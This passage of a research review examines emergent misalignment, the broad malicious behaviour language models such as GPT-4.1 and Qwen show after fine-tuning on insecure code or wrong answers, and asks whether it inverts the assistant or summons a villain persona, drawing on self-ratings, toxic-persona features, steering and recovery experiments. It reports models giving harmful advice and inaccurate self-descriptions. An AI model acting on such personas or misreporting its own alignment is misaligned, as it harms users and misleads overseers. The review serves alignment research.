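The models' self-ratings also recovered faster than their behaviour. Correct trivia undid 44% of the rise in harmful answers (0.28 of 0.64) but at least 77% of the rise in self-rated harmfulness (0.48 of at most 0.62). Most of the gap came from the two smaller models, since the full-size one returned to 0.18 for harmful answers. Anyone using self-ratings to judge whether a model was safe again would have approved the smaller models too early.

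Learning to answer wrongly could explain much of the trivia result, as it could for the moral questionnaire. The original GPT-4.1 calls itself harmless, so a model that answers everything wrongly would call itself harmful. Training on correct answers would undo this. The models trained on insecure code didn't learn to answer questions wrongly, and their self-ratings changed less.

The ratings on individual pairs reveal more about character. The original model scored near zero on all six pairs, so a fully inverted assistant should score near 1 on all of them. After training on wrong trivia answers, full-size GPT-4.1 scored 0.89 for being unhelpful but only 0.56 for being evil. After training on insecure code, it scored 0.66 for being evil but only 0.33 for being dishonest. Mixing an inverted assistant's answers with the ordinary assistant's would lower all the scores to about the same level.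 The trivia-trained model's description instead fits something that gives useless answers, and the code-trained model's description fits a villain who considers himself honest.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. After training on insecure code, self-ratings were between 0.28 and 0.41 for Qwen and averaged 0.36 for GPT-4.1, although the scores cover slightly different traits. Vaugrante and colleagues emphasise that this is far above the original model's score, whereas Weckauff and colleagues focus on the model still calling itself aligned when it has to choose. Taking the majority of ten answers also hides occasional admissions. A model that chose the misaligned description 36% of the time would choose it in most of the ten answers in only about 11% of trials.

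### Can the model still play a character?

All of these tests rely on there being a character to describe. There may not be one if Costa and Vicente are right about persona-model collapse, which is damage to a model's ability to keep characters distinct. To test for this damage, they measured how well models answer the moral questionnaire in assigned roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants.

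Each model gave 30,000 ratings from 0 to 5 (30 statements, 100 roles and ten repetitions). Costa and Vicente used them to calculate two quantities:

susceptibility S = average spread between roles, for the same statement

robustness R = 1 ÷ average spread between repetitions, for the same role and statement

The spread is the standard deviation. A high S means different roles give different answers, and a high R means each role gives the same answer every time. The table shows how S and R changed from the original model after training on secure code (the harmless control) and after training on insecure code.

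| Model | S after secure code | S after insecure code | R after secure code | R after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −9% | +112% | −43% | −69% |
| GPT-4.1 | −20% | +37% | −54% | −66% |
| Qwen3-235B | +2% | +61% | −77% | −88% |

Across all four models, including Qwen3.5, S rose by an average of 70% after insecure code. R fell by 75%, compared with 60% after secure code. An earlier version of the paper used DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3.5 and reported an average rise of 55% in S and an average fall of 65% in R. Costa and Vicente dropped DeepSeek because it answered most open questions with code after either kind of training, which suggested that it was sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

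These models became much less robust after fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code. The drop was somewhat larger with insecure code, but most of it was not specific to harmful data. In GPT-4.1, for example, the spread between repetitions roughly doubled after fine-tuning on secure code and roughly tripled after fine-tuning on insecure code.

The rise in susceptibility is specific to harmful data, but it is harder to interpret. If characters were blending together, we might expect the differences between roles to shrink, but they grew. Costa and Vicente read any value far outside the normal range as a sign of damage. They found that 13 leading models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 for S and two others scored 0.92 and 1.04, while GPT-4o trained on insecure code scored 1.68. But if both a rise and a fall can count as collapse, a change in susceptibility alone isn't strong evidence of it.

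Exaggeration is a simpler explanation for the rise. Suppose a nurse rates a statement 3 and a soldier rates it 2, so the spread between them is 0.5. If training makes the model's answers more extreme, the nurse's rating may become 5 and the soldier's 0, and the spread rises to 2.5. The nurse still agrees with the statement more than the soldier does. Costa and Vicente found that extreme ratings became much more common after training on insecure code.

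Multiplying S by R gives a rough measure of how distinct the roles are relative to the noise within each one. For GPT-4o, it fell to 66% of its original value after training on insecure code (2.12 × 0.31) and to 52% after secure code (0.91 × 0.57). The figures are 47% and 37% for GPT-4.1, and 19% and 23% for Qwen3-235B. By this measure, insecure code blurred the roles more than secure code did only in Qwen3-235B. The models clearly became worse at playing characters, but it is doubtful that harmful training blurred the characters together more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

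Costa and Vicente found a related change inside Qwen3-235B. They estimated how many independent directions the model's internal activity uses to represent the differences between roles. In the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. That drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code, but averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only about half a point. The result comes from one model, and the analysis doesn't measure how much it would vary between training runs.

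Their comparison with toxic characters bears more directly on whether the model is an inverted assistant or a villain. They had the original GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B answer the moral questionnaire as eight such characters, including a vengeful prison guard and a ruthless hedge-fund executive. These characters gave low scores to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code, which answered without a role, gave high scores to both and raised their scores for other values, such as purity and respect for authority.

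None of the eight characters matches the misaligned models, which counts against the other-character account. But a moral inversion doesn't match them either, because it should also score low on care and fairness. The result is limited by the choice of villains, all of whom openly despise compassion. A saboteur who hides his intentions would claim to care about others, and so would a treacherous AI. It would help to repeat the comparison with characters like these, including an assistant that pretends to be good.

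Loss of coherence doesn't explain everything either. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the coherence of GPT-4o's answers to open questions fell only from 99.5 to 95.8 out of 100, even though its robustness fell by 69%. Qwen3-235B lost far more coherence, but it scored lower after fine-tuning on secure code (45.6) than on insecure code (51.2). Confusion and misalignment are therefore distinct, although a model can show both.

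Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment that would distinguish collapse from a change of character. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays assigned roles. If the model still became broadly malicious, emergent misalignment wouldn't require damage to the model's ability to play characters.

### How much can a self-description show?

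Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model writing as a malicious assistant can answer a question about its values as such an assistant would. It can therefore call itself misaligned without examining its own workings. The answer is part of the character's behaviour, like its advice about money or medicine, and researchers should trust it no more than they would trust the character.

This makes admitting to being misaligned more informative than denying it. An ordinary assistant almost never calls itself misaligned, so a model that does so consistently has changed in some way, even if it has only learned to give wrong answers. A denial could come from an ordinary assistant, a lying villain, a lying inverted assistant, or a model that still describes itself as it did before the training.

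Weckauff and colleagues' Qwen models chose the same kind of description nearly every time, so they weren't guessing at random. The average self-rating in Vaugrante and colleagues' study is harder to interpret. It was 0.53, close to the 0.5 that guessing would produce, and they scored ambiguous answers to two of their four kinds of question as exactly 0.5. The differences between pairs of traits show that the models weren't only guessing, but the average alone can't show whether a model has a bad opinion of itself or no settled opinion.

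Even an honest and consistent answer would not have shown whether the model was an inverted assistant, because the tests didn't offer a human character as a choice. Weckauff and colleagues' examples of an aligned and a misaligned system both begin by describing an AI assistant. A model writing as a human swindler would have to pick one of them, and would probably pick the misaligned one, as a truthful inverted assistant would.

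A better version of this test would have the model choose which description fits it from an ordinary assistant, an assistant with opposite values, a human criminal, an internet troll and a rogue AI from fiction. Researchers would first have the original model play each character and record its choices, because a character that lies may not choose its own description but could still choose predictably. They would then compare the fine-tuned model's choices with these records. They would also ask it for details that the descriptions don't mention, such as where it lives or what it did before this conversation. An inverted assistant should answer these questions as an AI, while a human criminal should describe a human life.

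## Fourth test: what changes inside the model

A fine-tuned model may describe itself falsely, but researchers can also examine its internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. The list gives a position in a space with one dimension per number, and a concept such as sarcasm often corresponds to a direction in that space. If fine-tuning inverts the assistant, the activity should move opposite to the direction for the assistant or its values, whereas if it brings out another character, the activity should move towards directions for villains, trolls or saboteurs.

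A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. The features have no labels, so researchers name each one by reading the texts where it is most active. To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, they give both versions the same prompts and measure how much each feature's average activity has changed.

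A feature that rises may only be a side effect, so researchers also use steering. While the model runs, they change its activity at one layer:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

A negative strength subtracts the feature's direction. If adding a feature makes a normal model misaligned, and subtracting it makes a misaligned model behave well, the feature helps cause the misalignment.

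### The features that rose

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activity from GPT-4o's base model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight other subjects, then listed the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on 44 test prompts. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

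The researchers call the most powerful feature the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also activates on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature's activation alone separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

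Most of the other nine features involve sarcasm or fiction. One is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, another on satire, and another on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. The feature closest to a switch for inversion is labelled "what not to do" and responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. A model that reversed its own good advice might well use this feature. But this kind of sarcasm is also a familiar joke in the pretraining text, and the toxic persona feature had a stronger effect.

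The mix of features depended on the training data. Obviously wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, raised the features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction. Subtly wrong advice raised a feature for understatement, and insecure code produced the most distinctive mix. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers, so behaviour partly matched the features. No fine-tuned model behaved quite like GPT-4o steered with any single feature, so each seems to blend several characters or styles.

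The researchers also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still gave no misaligned answers on the evaluation. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's early rise is mild evidence against inversion. A feature's activity can't be negative, so if a trait moves from good to bad, the feature for the good trait should fall to zero before the feature for its opposite activates. Here the toxic persona feature rose while the models still behaved well. The evidence is mild because these are averages over many tokens, and the trait could have reversed on a few of them.

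This search was also limited because it began with the features that rose most. It was bound to find something that rose, and it would have missed an assistant feature that fell.

### The features that fell

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported the complementary search, using the same autoencoder to examine the 1,000 features that fell most after training on bad advice. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour concern answering questions or giving advice, including planning advice and supportive advice between peers. Others are less obvious, such as a feature for grief-filled news.

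Adding back the feature that fell most worked best, reducing misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model while keeping incoherence below 1%. The other restoring features made answers less coherent. In web text, the best-performing feature responds to instructional writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone, and in conversations it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

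Both the inversion account and the other-character account predict that villain features rise and assistant features fall. Suppose a model gives 95% of its weight to the assistant, 1% to a villain and 4% to other characters. If training raises the villain to 20% and the rest keep their old proportions, the assistant falls to about 77%. This happens because the total must stay at 100%, even though training hasn't pushed against the assistant specifically.

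Inversion produces the same pattern, since reversing a trait lowers the feature for it and raises the feature for its opposite.

Subtracting the assistant features from the original GPT-4o is a more informative test. If the villain were simply an inverted assistant, this should make the model malicious. OpenAI found that many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when subtracted. For the toxic persona and similar features, adding them caused misalignment and subtracting them reduced it. When GPT-5 compared answers steered with the assistant persona feature, it described those with the feature subtracted as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". Without the assistant persona, the model seems able to take on many other characters, including a villain.

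The feature most closely tied to the assistant's identity fell more than any other, although moral inversion predicted that this identity would survive fine-tuning. A defender of moral inversion can reply that the feature represents the assistant's role and tone, and that only the assistant's values should reverse. But role and tone are part of the identity that was predicted to survive.

OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one, and suggests testing this on personas that aren't misaligned. The model that learned to swear would be a good candidate. If its assistant persona feature fell as far as it does in a misaligned model, that would show only that the model had left its usual role.

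### Where the villains come from

The OpenAI results come from one family of models whose weights are not public. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and compared it with a copy trained on good answers in the same subject. Features for jailbreaks, role-play, sarcasm and manipulation rose, and features for assistant identity fell.

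They picked 126 of the rising and falling features by reading their descriptions, then steered with each. About a fifth caused misalignment in models trained on good answers. The table shows the strongest feature in each model, with incoherent answers limited to 10% during steering. The last column gives the highest rate after fine-tuning on any of the three harmful datasets.

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers under steering | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning |
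|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

Steering with random features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so the content of the chosen features matters. But how much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused. A list of the features that changed most is therefore a poor guide to what makes the model misbehave.

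The Gemma 3 feature is the best candidate for an inverted assistant in these studies. It activates on prompts that try to make an assistant "uncensored" or "evil", and steering with it makes the model call itself a "harmful assistant" and describe cruel plans. But it also represents a character that people have often written about in jailbreak prompts. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced three different speakers: a megalomaniac who wants the world to worship him, a moralist with fixed ideas about men and women, and an agitator. The last two are hard to describe as the opposite of an assistant.

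To find out what kind of text these features represent, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the harmful features. The top documents included stories and fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, and mocking opinion pieces. The documents come from an open collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data, so they show what the features respond to, not what created them. Still, if the misaligned persona came only from reversing the assistant, there would be no particular reason to expect it to resemble characters from fan pages.

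Fine-tuning on the villain documents mostly failed to reproduce emergent misalignment. Models trained on lightly edited versions gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and about a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random documents led to a rate of 4.0% in the same setting, so both the villainous content and the form of the text contributed.

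Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. This would explain why stories about villains are not enough, since the model learns nothing from them about how the assistant behaves, and why the label "Assistant" made such a difference in the base-model experiment. The resulting model would keep the assistant's role but have a villain's values. A user could easily mistake it for an inverted assistant, even though its values came from the pretraining persona.

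### What lies opposite the assistant

Instead of starting with misaligned models, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that ordinary assistants can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and recorded the average activity for each role. The assistant axis is a simple difference:

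assistant axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity over the other roles

Steering away from the assistant along this axis produced different characters in different models, not one evil opposite. Qwen tended to take on a human identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, and Llama split evenly between human and nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical, and Qwen, playing a debugger, said "I pray to the god of the code".

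The roles' positions show why. Lu and colleagues calculated the ten main dimensions along which the model's activity varies between roles. The assistant lies almost at one end of the first dimension, near evaluators and consultants, while bards, tricksters and ghosts lie at the other end. On the other nine, the assistant is much nearer the middle. Reversing a value near the middle barely changes it, so the assistant's mirror image in this space would differ from it mainly on the first dimension and would be closer to a bard than to a malicious character such as a poisoner.

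Distance from the assistant does make harm more likely. When Lu and colleagues first put Qwen into a role and then made a harmful request, its position on the axis correlated with harmful compliance at between 0.39 and 0.52, which leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model complied more often as the demon. The character that replaces the assistant therefore also has a large effect on whether the model behaves badly.

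A defender of inversion could fairly object that the axis compares the assistant with the average of 275 other characters, most of whom aren't evil, so steering away from the assistant leads towards that average by construction. The result still counts against full inversion, in which moving away from the assistant is the same as moving towards its opposite. To test moral inversion, we need a direction for the assistant's values alone.

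### Is there a direction for good and bad?

Moral inversion requires a simple way to reverse many of the model's values at once, and there are signs that one exists. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measured the cosine of the angle between the directions for seven traits in several models. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and openness to correction tended to have positive cosines with one another, and negative ones with sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. Pushing a model away from honesty would therefore tend to weaken the other good traits and strengthen the bad ones.

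The pattern was clearest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen. It is only a tendency, and the traits don't all lie on a single line. One push therefore wouldn't produce the reversal that moral inversion predicts, in which each trait reverses in proportion to its original strength.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives more direct evidence that such a direction can cause misalignment. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected how the speaker was described. These differences pointed in similar directions across four subjects, including code and sports. Together they define a subspace, a small set of directions and all their combinations.

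Adding this subspace to the model, which had received no harmful training, caused it to give misaligned but coherent answers up to 45.4% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice, which reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%.

The model therefore already had an internal contrast between cautious and reckless speakers, and moving it towards the reckless end was enough to make it broadly harmful. Moral inversion needs this sort of structure, but the structure also fits the other-character account, because many villains are reckless speakers. The removal experiment also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad adviser.

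*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied a related effect, in which well-behaved training data leads to misalignment. The misalignment directions for different subjects were nearly unrelated, which rules out a single "evilness" direction in that setting.

### How cheap is general badness?

Nardo's argument about traits and signs implies that the opposite of a trained character should be easy to specify. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), a research update on LessWrong, comes closest to measuring how easy. It examines why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes bad in general rather than only about medicine.

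After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't confine the misalignment to medical questions. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. When the researchers added enough good advice to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

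Adding a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour on other subjects kept the misalignment narrow. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but training doesn't reach it without the penalty.

The general solution fitted the medical training data better than the narrow one, and did so with a smaller change to the model, measured by the size of the added numbers. Its fit also deteriorated more slowly when the researchers mixed random noise into those numbers. When they removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model, it became generally misaligned.

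Oddly, a model that gives bad answers on every subject fits the medical data better than one that gives bad answers only on medicine. A commenter suggested that this is because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, which can't be done with certainty. Pain in the jaw, for example, might be a dental problem. Suppose the general model gives the bad answer a probability of 90%. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Suppose the narrow model would give the bad answer 90% if the question is medical and 1% if it isn't. If it assigns a 95% probability to the question being medical, it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 86%. Its loss is about 0.16. The general model avoids this extra loss because its answer doesn't depend on whether the question is medical.

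The results support part of Nardo's argument, because this network evidently stores general badness in a form that a small change can bring out. The general solution was a small change inside the model, but it had a large effect on behaviour, about twice that of the narrow solution, even on medical questions.

But this comparison is between general and narrow badness, while Nardo's claim requires a comparison between the assistant's opposite and some other bad character. "Be a villain" has no conditions either, so it would have the same advantage over "be bad only about medicine" as "be the opposite of an assistant" does. Another commenter reported that changing a model's personality generally takes less data than teaching it a rule with an arbitrary condition. If so, general badness is easier to learn for reasons unrelated to its being the assistant's opposite.

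The experiment also can't show that assistant training made bad behaviour in general easy to learn, because it used only a trained assistant. Repeating it on the base model that the assistant was trained from would test this. If the Waluigi effect is real, the general solution should have a smaller advantage in the base model. If pretraining had already grouped many kinds of bad behaviour together, the advantage should be similar in both models.

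Some evidence suggests that the misalignment direction comes from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but we would not expect it if the direction depended on the first model's later training.

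### How quickly the assistant returns

If the inversion account is right, restoring the assistant should take as little training as corrupting it. OpenAI's researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of training steps on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

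The recovery was less complete on a wider set of questions, where some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good data from another subject seems to suppress the general misalignment without fully removing the habit that caused it.

Recovery was faster than the original change, which weakens the support that its speed seems to give inversion. Betley and colleagues found that 500 examples of insecure code were too few to misalign GPT-4o, so reversing the change took less than a quarter of the data needed to cause it. This ratio is unreliable because the two experiments may have used different training settings. But a large difference would fit a model in which the assistant had remained the main character throughout, and training only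 had to restore some of the weight it had lost.

Rao and colleagues' finding about response length is another reason for caution. In their experiment, 40 examples of safe financial advice sharply reduced misalignment, and a second round of risky advice brought it back only after they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. Repeating the GPT-4o experiment with matched lengths would show whether the model really needed so little training to recover.

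### The missing angle

The most direct test would measure the angle between the misalignment direction and the negative of the assistant direction. Nobody appears to have published this measurement, although two studies come close.

Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment direction with the direction of drift back towards the base model. Fine-tuning caused a large drift, but the drift wasn't specific to harmful data and was nearly at right angles to the misalignment direction. This counts against the idea that a model becomes misaligned by losing its post-training, and against the idea that misalignment literally reverses everything post-training added. But post-training teaches a model to take turns, follow instructions and format its answers, as well as to be good, so its overall direction may have little to do with values.

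Nadaf compared the reckless-speaker subspace with Lu and colleagues' assistant direction and found an average cosine of 0.565. Unrelated directions in 5,120 dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so the two clearly overlap. We can't tell from this figure whether misalignment runs with the assistant direction or against it, because a subspace contains every direction together with its negative. Nadaf then took the overlapping part out of the subspace and repeated the removal experiment with the rest. Misalignment still fell to zero. If misalignment were only movement against the assistant direction, removing the rest shouldn't have prevented it.

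Even a signed angle would need careful interpretation. In an invented example, the first coordinate measures how much the model resembles the assistant, with zero for an average character, and the second measures how much it resembles a villain. The original assistant is at (1, 0).

| Result of fine-tuning | New position | Change | Cosine with the negative assistant direction | Distance moved against the assistant |
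|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost training | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Inverted assistant | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Villain | (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.8, 0.9) | 0.66 | 0.8 |

A cosine of 1 fits both inversion and lost training, so researchers can distinguish them only by the distance moved. Becoming a villain also gives a fairly high cosine, because the model stops being an assistant. To support inversion, researchers would need to find both a cosine close to 1 and movement well past zero.

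They would also need to subtract the changes that harmless fine-tuning causes, since most of the change inside a model may be unrelated to misalignment. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's models, the cosine between the total change and the misalignment direction was only 0.17. They should then measure the change along two directions, one for the assistant's identity and one for its values. Full inversion predicts a reversal on both, while moral inversion predicts one only on values. A model that had become someone else should show a large change that neither direction accounts for.
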